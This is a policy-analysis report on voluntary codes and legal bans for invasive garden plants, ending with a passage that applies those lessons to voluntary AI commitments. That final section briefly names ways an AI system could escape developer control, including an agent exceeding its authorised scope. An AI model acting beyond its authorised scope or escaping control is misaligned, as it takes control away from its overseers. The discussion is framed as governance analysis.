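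Even ten nurseries that trusted one another would have little financial reason to withdraw the shrub if other people paid for the damage. A bad reputation or a new law could hurt them, but Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that an industry as a whole often bears the cost of failing to regulate itself. A nursery that keeps selling the shrub therefore suffers only part of the harm it does to the trade's reputation, and it benefits when other nurseries behave well.

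A tax on invasive plants would make sellers bear more of the cost. Hulme and colleagues doubt that either a tax or a minimum price agreed by the trade is viable. Of all the measures in the survey, Swiss businesses were least willing to charge more for known invasive plants.

### Who pays to find out whether a plant is safe?

Codes of conduct can't work well unless somebody assesses the plants, and Hulme and colleagues estimate that many hundreds of species need a weed risk assessment. An importer without exclusive rights to sell a plant has little reason to pay for its assessment, because competitors can also sell the plant once it passes.

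Suppose an assessment costs £8,000 and a new shrub will earn £20,000 in profit over the years. An importer with exclusive rights would make £12,000 after paying for the assessment. If four competitors also sell the shrub and all five share the profit equally, each receives £4,000. The importer then loses £4,000, while its competitors keep their full shares because they didn't pay for the assessment. These figures are invented, but the importer would lose money whenever its share of the profit was smaller than the cost of the assessment.

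The importer also risks paying for an assessment that brings no benefit, because the plant may fail or be among the roughly 20% of screened species that assessors cannot confidently classify. Sellers have even less incentive to assess a plant that nurseries already sell, since a good result would gain them nothing and a bad one would put pressure on them to give up sales.

New Zealand makes industry pay to have new plants assessed, while Australia's government covers the cost. Hulme and colleagues report that New Zealand has approved fewer than 100 plant species for cultivation since the late 1990s, while Australia let in more than 1,500 alien species. They conclude that having to pay for assessments deters importers.

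The gap is large enough to make this plausible, but the comparison is rough. Australia has a bigger market and a wider range of climates, and its figure comes from a 2008 source, while New Zealand's comes from a 2017 one. A rule that makes importers pay may keep out harmless plants as well as risky ones, since importers may not bother to have either assessed.

An industry levy would spread the cost across all the businesses that benefit, but Hulme and colleagues note that the trade can resist paying. A charity can also pay, as happened with PlantRight in California.

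### Ignorance or interest?

Many codes rely on the idea that sellers will change once they understand the problem. FPS Public Health's *What is this code of conduct?*, a Belgian government page, describes the country's code as a self-regulation tool based on awareness, education and voluntary adoption. This approach suits sellers who don't know which plants are invasive, but is less useful for those who know and need the income from selling them.

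Many sellers in Switzerland knew that some ornamental plants threaten the environment. In autumn 2012, Humair and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,331 members of the national horticultural association in German-speaking areas, and 625 replied. Respondents judged 18 ornamentals, including four on the country's Black List of plants known to cause damage. Of the respondents, 85% considered butterfly bush an environmental threat, 70% cherry laurel, 69% black locust and 54% Japanese honeysuckle.

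Respondents were less likely to call a plant a threat the more important they thought it was to their own business. Profit may have affected their judgement, or people may worry less about plants they handle every day. The survey cannot separate the two explanations. Humair and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may also have played down the risks to discourage regulation.

The survey then asked what respondents would be willing to do or support. The table shows average scores out of 6.

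| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tell customers about invasive plants | 5.31 |
| Promote native plants | 4.73 |
| Remove Black List plants from stock | 4.64 |
| Ban imports of plants that have been invasive in another country | 4.50 |
| Stop selling any non-native plant until someone shows it is harmless | 3.90 |
| Ban imports of any non-native plant that might become invasive | 3.36 |
| Charge more for Black List plants | 3.00 |

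Support was highest for giving customers information, which costs a business little. Respondents were also fairly willing to remove Black List plants from stock, which would reduce sales for some of them, but nobody checked whether they did so.

Humair and colleagues combined all of these answers, along with two others about regulation, into a single measure of willingness to act. People were more willing if they saw invasive plants as a bigger problem and less willing if they saw more benefit in non-native plants, and the two effects were almost equally strong (standardised coefficients of 0.39 and −0.35). The benefits included cultural value as well as money, so the second effect is not purely commercial.

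Most respondents earned their living from landscaping, gardening or a mixture of trades, and only 7% relied mainly on tree nurseries. The tree nurseries were somewhat less willing to act than the largest group of businesses, which combined horticulture, landscape architecture and gardening. This would make sense if growers had more to lose, but the finding comes from only 43 businesses.

*Assessing awareness to aid action* (Bhutia, Khuroo and Aravind, 2026) surveyed plant buyers and sellers in Bengaluru, India, in 2022 and 2023, using interviews at 44 nurseries and online responses. Only 5% of the 67 sellers were familiar with the term "invasive species", compared with just under 30% of the 200 buyers.

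About 79% of the sellers stocked *Lantana camara*, a shrub that arrived in India as an ornamental in 1807 and has since become highly invasive. Only 8% knew it was invasive. More than 80% of sellers could not say where the plants shown to them in photographs came from. India's quarantine rules would not have helped them much, since only one of the 57 weeds on the official list is recorded as invasive in the country's main database of alien plants.

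Ignorance is therefore a reasonable explanation for lantana sales in Bengaluru. However, people can know how a plant behaves without knowing the technical term, and respondents called lantana a "wild plant" and knew that it grew in forests.

Bhutia and colleagues also told sellers about invasive plants and asked whether they would pass the information on to customers. About 57% said they would, 10% said they would not, and 31% did not answer. Small nurseries were more willing to discuss the risks, while larger ones would not let the researchers hand out a brochure. Commercial interests could still keep sellers from acting once they knew about the problem. The researchers did not ask the harder question of whether sellers would stop selling lantana.

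In California, sellers fall between these two groups. All the nurseries in the Bay Area survey had heard of invasive species, but two thirds named a lack of information as an obstacle to doing more. A manager may know that invasive plants are a problem and still not recognise one on a delivery list, especially if it is listed under the wrong name. Training can solve that problem, but it can't remove the cost of withdrawing a popular plant.

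### Arguments over which plants are invasive

Sellers and ecologists don't always agree on which plants are harmful, sometimes for good reason. A plant may be invasive in one climate and harmless in another, so a nursery that ships plants across a large country can't apply one answer everywhere. Hulme and colleagues report that people with different interests often disagree about the criteria for putting a plant on a prohibited list, which is one reason these lists are rarely complete.

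The two sides may not agree on where a plant comes from. On average, 20% of the Swiss respondents classified a non-native plant as native, and for one species 44% did. For every plant in the survey, people who thought it was native were less likely to consider it a threat. Humair and colleagues therefore suggest that campaigns may work better if they explain the damage a familiar plant causes instead of stressing its foreign origin.

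The trade is sometimes more cautious than the official lists. About 68% of respondents considered Russian vine (*Fallopia baldschuanica*) a threat, though it was on neither the Black List nor the Watch List of potentially harmful plants. Swiss authorities allowed gardeners to use it at the time, even though the country's prohibited list included a group of plants it belongs to.

Cultivars cause further disputes. A grower may want credit for breeding a safer variety, but Hulme and colleagues warn that a non-invasive cultivar may revert to an invasive form. Assessors have to decide whether to judge the cultivar or the whole species.

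Money also affects these arguments. Humair and colleagues cite a survey in Connecticut in which far more members of the trade opposed bans on economically important plants than bans on unimportant ones. An objection to listing a plant may be scientific, commercial or both, and the people making it have little reason to separate the two.

An agreed list can also give every party a veto. Under the Dutch agreement, any change needed the written consent of all signatories. Even so, they appear to have moved variable-leaf watermilfoil from the list of plants that needed only a warning to the list of those to withdraw.

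### What gardeners ask for

Nurseries often say they stock what customers want. When respondents to the Swiss survey rated possible benefits of non-native plants, they agreed most strongly that native plants alone lack some properties customers want (4.77 out of 6). They were split on whether non-native plants are easier to sell (3.51).

Hulme and colleagues report that gardeners choose plants for flower size, colour and foliage, and want them to grow reliably with little maintenance. In Bengaluru, people most often grew plants at home for their beauty, but ease of maintenance was the main consideration when they chose a particular plant. An attractive, low-maintenance plant need not be invasive, but the reliable growth that gardeners want can also help plants survive outside gardens.

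When Bhutia and colleagues explained invasive plants to buyers in Bengaluru, 89% said they would prefer a safer plant even if it cost slightly more. Their answers are a weak guide to what they would do in a shop, because the interviewers had just told them about the harm, they weren't spending any money, and people tend to give answers that make them look responsible. Hulme and colleagues note that buyers are sensitive to price, so a large enough price difference might influence them.

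A buyer who prefers safe plants also has to be able to recognise them. Bhutia and colleagues describe Australia's Gardening Responsibly scheme, in which only registered sellers may display a certified label for low-risk species. Such a label may give nurseries a commercial reason to stock safer plants, but it does less to discourage them from selling invasive plants to buyers who don't look for it.

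### Why buyers can't reward good nurseries

Codes are supposed to help responsible nurseries attract customers. Hulme and colleagues argue that they can do this only if buyers know which businesses have joined, and someone regularly checks those businesses' conduct and publishes the results. Without checks, customers can't tell a nursery that withdraws its best-selling invasive shrub from one that signs the code and keeps selling it. The honest nursery loses sales that the other keeps, without gaining a better reputation. This convincingly explains why few nurseries adopt codes.

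Hulme and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that nursery codes have "never" included monitoring, evaluation and public disclosure. The Dutch agreement provided for annual government inspections and evaluations, and every four years the partners also had to consider whether a voluntary agreement was an effective approach. EPPO's *The Netherlands* (2011) described the planned monitoring. In 2014, Verbrugge and colleagues published an evaluation that included the inspections, and Verbrugge later co-wrote the paper with Hulme.

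The criticism is fairer on disclosure and penalties. The Dutch agreement did not require anyone to publish the inspectors' reports or name businesses that broke their promises, and it set no fines. A five-member committee could settle disputes with binding rulings. Any party could leave with a year's notice, counted from the next annual meeting.

Shoppers had no official list of good and bad stores, so customers rewarding good stores are unlikely to have caused the steep fall in sales of the withdrawn plants. Businesses may have cared more about what inspectors, the ministry and the water boards thought of them. For a small trade with regular inspections, public disclosure may be less important than Hulme and colleagues suggest. It is probably more important for a code covering thousands of nurseries, because their owners don't all meet.

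Dutch garden retailers already accept published outside checks for pesticide residues. Under a voluntary code called Ambitie 5.0, a laboratory buys plants from garden centres and tests them. CLM's *Residumeting bestrijdingsmiddelen tuinplanten 2024* (2024) names the seven retail groups whose stores the testing covered, all of which had signed the code.

*Bestrijdingsmiddelen in tuinplanten 2025* (Nieboer, Folkersma and colleagues, 2025) reports the following year's pesticide tests, in which the garden-centre association that signed the water plant agreement took part. Testing for pesticides requires a laboratory, whereas a trained botanist can identify many invasive plants by sight. The practical obstacles to auditing an invasive plant code therefore seem small, at least for the large chains.

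### The chemical industry's experience

The best-known research on voluntary codes without penalties concerns the American chemical industry. Its trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets for reducing pollution and assessed their own progress each year.

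King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Companies whose emissions were high for their size and branch of the industry were more likely to join. Large and well-known companies, which had the most to gain from a better public image, were also more likely to join. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

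A stricter analysis comparing each company with itself over time found no significant difference in improvement. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this test had little chance of detecting an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The evidence gives no sign that membership in Responsible Care made companies improve faster, though it doesn't establish that membership made them worse.

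King and Lenox describe two ways a code without penalties can fail. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also adopt the code on paper but avoid the work it requires, which is a form of moral hazard. Both can happen under a nursery code, where a garden centre could sign to improve its image, put up a poster and leave its stock unchanged.

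Total emissions from the industry, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half. Anyone who looked only at members' progress could have credited the code with a decline that also occurred among non-members. The same mistake is possible with garden plants, since a species may disappear from signatories' shelves simply because it has gone out of fashion.

Responsible Care has since changed, and nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The association also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It doesn't compare this figure with one for non-members, so the effect of the audits is unclear.

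### When voluntary codes work

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute covered fewer companies, and they competed less because of government regulation. It also twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and the regulator ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

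The table compares these programmes with two agreements in the plant trade.

| Scheme | Businesses involved | Outside checks | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear industry | Few | Government regulator | Regulator could shut a plant | Rees judged it highly successful |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | About 180 members | None required | Expulsion, which the association never used | Members improved no faster than other firms |
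| Dutch water plants | A few growers and many shops | Annual government inspections | No fines | Withdrawn plants almost disappeared from shops |
| Florida's 45 plants | More than 2,200 association members | None | None | No visible reduction in availability |

A voluntary code is more likely to work when an industry has few businesses, because they can watch one another and each has more to lose if the code fails. In Canada, 63 companies accounted for more than 90% of chemical manufacturing capacity in 1994, according to *Voluntary Codes*, edited by Kernaghan Webb. But having few businesses is not enough. In the United States, members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, also produced most of the industry's output, yet they improved no faster than other firms.

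The successes differ more clearly from the failures in having outside checks, although four cases can't show which condition matters most. King and Lenox think self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people who can judge a company's conduct and have no stake in protecting it. Trade associations are badly placed to impose such penalties, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another. A nursery association that wanted to fine members for selling barberry might need legal advice first.

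A credible threat of law can make up for a code's weak penalties. Connecticut's growers gave up valuable barberry cultivars after legislators considered banning the whole species. The nuclear industry faced a regulator that was already active. Most nurseries that ignored the St. Louis code faced no comparable threat over the plants it covered.

Nurseries also face less public hostility than chemical companies. Nash, who studied codes from several American trade associations, found that associations imposed environmental codes on members only in industries the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Few people see garden centres that way, so a nursery association has less reason to risk losing members by demanding much of them.

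### The trade's replies

Codes of conduct ask nurseries to give up a small share of their plants, so the relevant cost is the profit on those plants minus whatever the nurseries earn from substitutes, not the value of the whole industry. That cost can still be high for a few popular species, which helps to explain the lobbying before Britain's sales bans. People in the trade can also point out that most garden plants cause no harm, and that gardening supports many jobs and gives pleasure to millions. Hulme and colleagues recognise that policymakers could see plant invasions as a minor drawback of a valuable industry.

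Swiss respondents also tended to agree that non-native plants belong to their gardening culture. This is a good argument against restricting gardeners to native plants, but the codes don't ask for that. It is a weaker defence of butterfly bush, which most respondents considered a threat. The trade has a better case against banning plants before there is evidence of harm, because most introduced plants never become invasive. But by the time the evidence is clear, a plant may be too widespread to remove.

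Sellers can also reasonably object that customers will buy the plant elsewhere. A nursery that acts alone may lose a lot of money and prevent very few plantings, which is a reason for all nurseries to stop together. The Swiss businesses seemed to accept this, since on average they leaned against the idea that trade in non-native plants needs no legal regulation. If enforced, a law can protect a nursery that wants to stop selling a plant from losing customers to competitors.

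## Do legal bans work better than voluntary codes?

Sales bans have not clearly outperformed voluntary codes. In two American states that ban certain water plants, roughly a third of the shops researchers visited still sold at least one banned plant. The Dutch agreement on water plants, a voluntary code with government inspectors, left far fewer such plants on sale. A law binds businesses that would never sign a code and can stop a new plant at the border, but these advantages matter little without enforcement.

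### Connecticut's banned water plants

Connecticut forbids the sale of 20 non-native water plants. For *The aquarium trade* (2012), June-Wells, Vossbrinck and colleagues sent an aquatic biologist to the state's aquarium shops to buy any plant that looked like a banned species. In 2008, eight of the 23 shops with live plants (35%) were selling at least one, and in 2010, 14 of 47 (30%) were.

The team visited different shops in 2010, so the two figures don't show a trend. Nobody counted how many shops sold these plants before the ban either, so the law's effect is unknown. It halved the share of shops selling them if two thirds had done so when it was legal, but had no effect if the share was already one third.

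Some of the shops may not have known what they were selling. Shops mislabeled *Egeria densa*, a common aquarium plant, half the time, and one of the wrong names they used belonged to a legal relative. The biologists also had trouble identifying plants. DNA tests showed that two of the 11 plants from 2010 that looked like fanwort (*Cabomba caroliniana*) were a species Connecticut allows. The team identified only two of seven watermilfoils, one by eye and one from its DNA. An inspector without a laboratory would sometimes accuse a shop that had done nothing wrong.

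Only 7% of the 29 chain stores sold a banned plant, compared with 56% of the 27 independents. California's store surveys found the same pattern under a voluntary programme, so independents seem less likely than chains to comply with either a law or a voluntary code.

The team went back in 2011 with an identification guide and a copy of the law. Most dealers were friendly, and some thought the state should stop wholesalers from selling the plants. Many of those wholesalers are in other states, where Connecticut's ban doesn't apply.

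### Wisconsin tries education

Wisconsin's rule on invasive species took effect in autumn 2009. Between March and June 2012, state staff visited 297 shops unannounced, without identifying themselves. *Outreach to Nurseries Regarding Ch. NR 40, Wis. Admin. Code*, a slide presentation by Watermolen from the state's Department of Natural Resources, reports that 33% of stores were selling regulated water plants. *Invasive Aquatic Plants in Trade*, an earlier presentation by Schreck and Wagner from the same project, reports that 39.4% of nurseries and the same share of aquarium shops were doing so. The two presentations probably count different sets of stores, since Schreck and Wagner report that only 165 of the 297 had water plants on display.

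In the Wisconsin study, between 60% and 67% of stores had no regulated plant on sale on the day they were visited. Researchers often cite the study for a much worse result, which the store visits don't support. Hulme and colleagues write that fewer than half of more than 1,000 American nurseries complied with the rules, citing a 2015 paper by Oele and colleagues, who ran the study.

The lower figure may come from the questionnaires that the project posted to 583 businesses in 2012 and 525 in 2013, which would also explain the "more than 1,000". When Schreck and Wagner compared shops' own answers with what visitors saw, 30% were selling regulated plants and another 23% had none on show but reported selling them. The remaining 47% neither displayed regulated plants nor reported selling them. But the questionnaire asked about plants stocked in the past five years, a period that began before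 the rule existed, so some of the reported sales may have been legal. "Fewer than half" is therefore defensible only on the strictest reading of the data.

The visits understate the problem a little. Staff returned to some shops every two weeks and found that stock kept changing, especially in aquarium shops, so a shop with nothing illegal on one visit might have something illegal on a later one.

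Ignorance of the law does not seem to explain why nurseries sold regulated plants. The state had written to licensed nurseries about the rule, but never to unlicensed nurseries or pet shops, and 38.8% of the licensed nurseries sold regulated plants, compared with 33.3% of the unlicensed ones.

The department then tried much harder to inform retailers. In the summer of 2012 it mailed 584 of them an explanation of the rules and a photographic guide, and over the following months staff visited about 100 in person. When the department counted again in May and June 2013, 30% of stores were selling regulated plants, and the personal visits had worked no better than the letters. The difference of three percentage points from the first count could easily be chance, since the second was based on 146 survey visits.

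The share of plants labelled with a full scientific name rose from 28% to 42% in nurseries and from 4% to 19% in aquarium shops. Mislabelling also rose, from 4% to 10% in aquarium shops, perhaps because a shop that starts writing scientific names has more chances to get one wrong.

Watermolen asks whether retailers simply expected no consequences for breaking the rule. That seems likely, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the department planned to add enforcement only after the 2013 count. He also reports that most businesses complied quickly once staff notified them. That makes the small overall change hard to explain unless other shops had started selling the plants in the meantime.

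By 2016 the state had "stepped enforcement". Bartkowiak's *How Are We Attempting To Control Invasives In The Marketplace* describes a process that starts with education, and a business that keeps breaking the rule eventually gets a citation and a fee. Repeating the 2012 visits would show whether the threat of a fee achieved what the photographic guides did not.

### The law and the codes side by side

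| Scheme | Type | Who checked | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 20 water plants | Law | Researchers | 35% of shops selling (2008) | 30%, different shops (2010) |
| Wisconsin, water plants | Law | State staff, for research | 33% of shops selling (2012) | 30% (2013) |
| Netherlands, seven water plants | Code | Government inspectors | 0.72 batches per store (2010) | 0.03 (2011 and 2012) |
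| California, PlantRight's list | Code | Volunteers | 44% of shops selling (2014) | 20% (2021) |
| Florida, 45 plants | Code | Nobody at the time | 18 species in a trade catalogue (1999) | 18 species (2004) |

Both American bans were already in force at the first count, so the table shows how much selling continued despite them but not how much they reduced sales. Conservation Evidence's *Parrot's feather*, a short review of attempts to reduce trade in that plant, rates the Connecticut ban and the Dutch code jointly as "likely to be beneficial". The two studies can support little more than a joint rating, because only the Dutch one includes a count from before the rule.

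Parrot's feather allows a closer comparison because it was banned in Wisconsin and covered by the voluntary code in the Netherlands. In 2012, more than two years into Wisconsin's ban, 27% of the nursery stores in Schreck and Wagner's survey were selling it. In 2011 and 2012, Dutch inspectors found about three batches of the seven withdrawn plants combined per 100 store visits.

The Dutch and Wisconsin shops weren't identical, and the Dutch trade depends on a few growers who had signed the agreement. Even so, if legal force mattered most, the gap would be expected to run the other way. Dutch shops knew that an inspector who could recognise the plant was coming, while many Wisconsin shops had never received a letter about the rule.

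Other evidence favours legal bans. Belgian water-garden centres stopped selling three EU-banned plants but still sold four that only the code covered, and Massachusetts nurseries offered very few of the plants their state prohibits. A law also gives inspectors powers that no code provides. Dutch officials, for example, could take giant salvinia off sale even when a business had never agreed to stop selling it.

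It is probably more useful to compare enforced rules with unenforced ones than to compare laws with voluntary codes. An enforced law should work better than an enforced code, if only because it also covers businesses that haven't signed the code, but nobody has measured the results of both in the same market.

### How Britain's list shrank from 15 plants to five

The trade can weaken a ban before it becomes law. In 2007 the British government consulted on banning the sale of 15 plants, including Japanese knotweed, *Rhododendron ponticum*, Himalayan balsam and water hyacinth. The ban it announced in 2013 covered only five of them, all water plants: floating pennywort, water primrose, parrot's feather, *Crassula helmsii* and the floating fern *Azolla filiculoides*.

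Part of the reason was the trade's fair objection that several of the 15 were already so common in the wild that stopping sales would hardly affect their spread. But Hulme and colleagues also quote the Ornamental Aquatic Trade Association, which told its members that it had "campaigned long and hard" to keep the list as short as possible. It kept off the list three species that together brought in more than $4 million a year.

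The argument about widespread plants doesn't explain every removal. Water hyacinth was removed even though it occupies less of Britain than almost any other plant on the original list. The European Union later banned both water hyacinth and *Lagarosiphon major*, another of the ten.

Surveys of the trade tend to miss this kind of opposition. Nurseries often say they support existing bans, but by then they have already had the plants they cared about removed from the list. Hulme and colleagues suggest surveying businesses before a government settles the list, to learn more accurately which plants they are willing to stop selling.

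### Why a ban does little for a common plant

The trade's objection had some merit, as an invented example shows. Suppose each wild population of a pond plant has a one in 20 chance each year of starting another, when ducks or floodwater carry fragments, and that buyers start ten new wild populations a year by throwing out surplus plants.

| Ponds already invaded | New populations from the wild | New populations from shops | Reduction if sales stop |
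|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 17% |

The ban prevents ten new populations of each plant, which is nearly all of the rare plant's new populations and a sixth of the common plant's. Real plants will differ from these examples, and a common plant may still be absent from a particular valley or island where a garden centre could introduce it.

For this reason, Hulme and colleagues expect Britain's ban to matter most for floating pennywort and water primrose, the two least common of the five plants. They think the other three may also need a coordinated campaign to remove them from the wild. The best time to ban a plant is therefore before it has done much damage, but a government then has the least evidence to present if a trade association objects.

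### The European Union's list

The EU's 2014 regulation on invasive alien species is much broader than a sales ban. It forbids the import, sale, keeping, cultivation and release of any plant on a single Union-wide list, according to a draft action plan for Britain (GB Horticulture PAP Working Group, 2022). A gardener who legally bought a listed plant years ago may not pass cuttings to a neighbour.

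Governments must also watch for listed species, act quickly against new arrivals and draw up plans for the main routes by which invasive species enter, including horticulture.

For a year after a species joins the list, businesses may sell their remaining stock of it to the public. Belgian shops were using this allowance during the first survey there.

In September 2022, Britain's version of the EU list, which it kept after leaving the EU, named 36 plants, while England's older wildlife law banned the sale of only three water plants. The EU has since added to its own list. Moving the decision to the European level may have made it harder for one country's trade association to get plants taken off the list, though the associations could still lobby in Brussels.

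A list of a few dozen plants is still short compared with the roughly 12,000 species in European gardens. Most of the plants that carry only a warning under Belgium's code, such as cherry laurel and butterfly bush, are popular garden shrubs, the kind governments find hardest to ban.

### Callery pear, barberry and the long goodbye

American states have recently begun to ban that sort of plant. Ohio stopped sales of Callery pear in January 2023, Pennsylvania in February 2024 and South Carolina in October 2024. Pennsylvania's ban on Japanese barberry took effect in 2023. Michigan's bans on both plants and Connecticut's ban on barberry take effect in 2028.

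These laws nearly always include a delay, and Wisconsin's is among the longest. When the state extended its list in May 2015, it gave nurseries five years to sell off newly restricted trees and shrubs and three years for other restricted plants. It did so because small growers have invested years in raising particular woody species, according to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis*. The state gave no grace period for plants in the stricter "prohibited" category.

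Bartkowiak notes that nurseries could not propagate or import any more of the restricted plants during the five-year sell-off, so the total was limited to what was already growing in the state. The sell-off could therefore do less harm than five more years of normal trade, depending on how large that stock was. A wholesaler with fields of half-grown barberry could still put many more plants into gardens before the deadline.

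The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources exempts some or all cultivars of several ornamental species from its ban, but treats every other cultivar and hybrid like its parent. Such exemptions make a ban easier for growers to accept but harder to enforce, because an inspector has to tell whether a potted plant is an exempt cultivar or a banned one.

It is too early to judge the Callery pear bans by the number of wild trees, because street trees planted in the 1990s will go on fruiting. Shop visits could show an effect on sales much sooner, but only if someone also counted the pears on sale before the ban, which Michigan and Connecticut still have time to do.

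### Scoring a plant before it arrives

Import rules avoid many of these problems because growers don't yet depend on the plants, but they require someone to predict which new plants will become invasive.

Australia's weed risk assessment was the first of its kind and the model for many others. It consists of 49 questions about a plant's climate, history elsewhere, growth and spread, and the answers add or subtract points. A plant that scores below 1 may enter, one that scores 1 to 6 needs more study, and one that scores above 6 is refused entry.

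Conser and colleagues report that in tests the screening tool correctly identified 90% to 100% of known invasive plants, but only 21% to 75% of harmless ones. A newer American government tool correctly identified 94% of major invaders and 97% of non-invaders.

Few introduced plants become invasive, so those percentages obscure how many harmless ones a test rejects. Suppose 1,000 new species arrive and ten of them (1%) would become invasive.

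| Test | Invaders caught, out of 10 | Harmless plants wrongly stopped, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Australian test at its best (100% and 75%) | 10 | about 250 |
| Australian test at its worst (90% and 21%) | 9 | about 780 |
| American government test (94% and 97%) | 9 | about 30 |

Even the most accurate of these would stop three harmless plants for every invader. Conser and colleagues think this is acceptable at a border, since letting in an invader costs far more than losing a harmless plant that nobody has started selling. It is much less acceptable to a nursery deciding whether to drop a plant it already grows.

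The Plant Risk Evaluation tool, a 19-question test for ornamentals, was designed with nurseries in mind. Its developers started with 56 questions from older tests and tried them on 21 invasive and 14 harmless plants. The invasive plants averaged 31 points and the harmless ones 10. The developers then dropped questions that didn't separate the two groups or that people could seldom answer. Many of the dropped questions concerned environmental damage, which nobody can describe for a plant that hasn't escaped yet.

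In the main trial, the shorter test correctly classified about 93% of the invaders and 97% of the harmless plants, counting "needs further evaluation" as a mistake. The second figure depends on a single plant out of 36, so it could be quite different in another trial. To avoid overstating the test's accuracy, the team left out everything known about each plant's behaviour in California.

### New Zealand and Australia

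Australia and New Zealand both use permitted lists, but only New Zealand charges importers for the assessment. It has approved fewer than 100 new plant species, compared with more than 1,500 in Australia, according to Hulme and colleagues. The gap in yearly approvals may be even wider. If the older Australian figure covers about ten years and New Zealand's covers about 20, Australia approved about 150 species a year and New Zealand fewer than five.

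Besides the fee and Australia's larger market and wider range of climates, several things could explain the difference:

- New Zealand's gardens were already full. The country has at least ten times as many plant species in cultivation as it has native species in the wild, so importers may have had less reason to look for more.

- The two approval processes are not the same. An importer may dread the paperwork, the delay or the chance of refusal as much as the bill.
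- Australia's total may include many plants for farming or forestry, which have little to do with gardens.

It would help a lot to know how many applications each country received. If New Zealand received few and approved most of them, something was discouraging importers from applying, whereas many applications and mostly refusals would mean its assessors were stricter.

Neither total directly measures invasions. Ornamentals in New Zealand usually take decades to naturalise, so the benefit of the country's import rules will not be visible for a long time. For now, the case for the rules is that they act before anyone has planted anything, which no code for retailers can do.

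A permitted list also needs effective border checks. New Zealand screens all arriving travellers, shipping containers and post for risky goods. Most countries don't, so gardeners there can get round even the strictest list by ordering plants online from abroad.

### Schemes that combine law and agreement

New Zealand's National Pest Plant Accord combines a legal ban with the industry participation of a voluntary code. The nursery industry, regional councils and central government agree on a list of plants that nobody may sell, propagate or distribute. Listed plants are "unwanted organisms" under the country's biosecurity law, so the ban also applies to nurseries that had no part in the agreement, and council officers can enforce it. This deals with the free-rider problem better than Florida's list or the St. Louis code did, but there is still a temptation to leave profitable plants off the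 list.

The GB Horticulture PAP Working Group conceded in its 2022 action plan that Britain's horticultural codes "appear to have had limited impact to date". About 200 non-native species are known to do harm in Great Britain, and the group estimated that 40% of them probably came through horticulture.

Under its plan, a government inspectorate would look for banned plants on sale, including online, and take action against sellers. It would also work with the Royal Horticultural Society to list the wrong names under which banned plants are traded. Such a list could have helped Belgian shops. The plan also includes warning labels for plants that remain legal, and a way for gardeners to report ornamentals that start to become invasive.

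The plan's most useful feature may be its proposed measures of success. Each year the group would check how many businesses sell banned species, how many use the labels and what share of the plants in trade has been assessed for risk. Most figures on the earlier British codes were for how many retailers had heard of them. However, the draft sets no targets or dates, and many of its actions amount to promises to develop proposals. The aquatic trade association that fought the 2013 ban was also a member of the group, and its involvement could help with compliance or keep the next list short.

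Hulme and colleagues propose a more systematic division of labour. An independent body would assess each plant already in the country, and the response would depend on that assessment and on how far the plant had spread.

| Result of the assessment | Response |
|---|---|
| Low risk | Sell with a green label |
| Uncertain | Sell with an amber label, and watch for escapes |
| High risk, still local in the wild | Legal sales ban and an eradication campaign |
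| High risk, already widespread | Voluntary withdrawal, a red label for what remains on sale, and control in the most valuable habitats |

This proposal applies the law where it can prevent the most spread, and it avoids a long fight over plants that a ban would barely affect. But widespread garden plants are often widespread because nurseries sold a lot of them, so many of the plants left to voluntary action will be the trade's best sellers. Voluntary action is the weakest instrument, and it has done worst with such plants. Florida's growers and the Belgian negotiators both kept them off their lists, and the Dutch labels on watch-list plants often failed.

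Defenders of the voluntary code could reply that little is lost if a ban wouldn't have worked anyway. That is reasonable for Japanese knotweed, which now spreads with little help from garden centres, but less convincing for a shrub like butterfly bush, which is common in some regions and scarce in others. Wisconsin instead used the law for both groups. It banned prohibited plants immediately and restricted plants, many of which were already established, more slowly. A regional ban with a long sell-off period would cost growers more than a red label, but it would stop the plant from reaching places it has not yet invaded.

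## What does the record suggest for voluntary commitments on AI?

The plant trade's record suggests that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep advanced AI systems under their developers' control. A system could end up running or acting outside that control if its developer released its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if a thief copied them, or if the system, working as an agent, exceeded the scope its developer authorised. There are far fewer AI developers than nurseries, which should make agreements easier. But it is much harder for outsiders to check what AI developers do, and firms outside an agreement can soon offer similar systems. No published work appears to compare nursery codes with AI commitments, so the comparisons in this section are this report's own.

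### How companies scored on their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each indicator. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

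The commitment to protect model weights bears most directly on escape, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because with three indicators per company, 11 companies at zero and no company earning full marks, the average can't exceed 21%.

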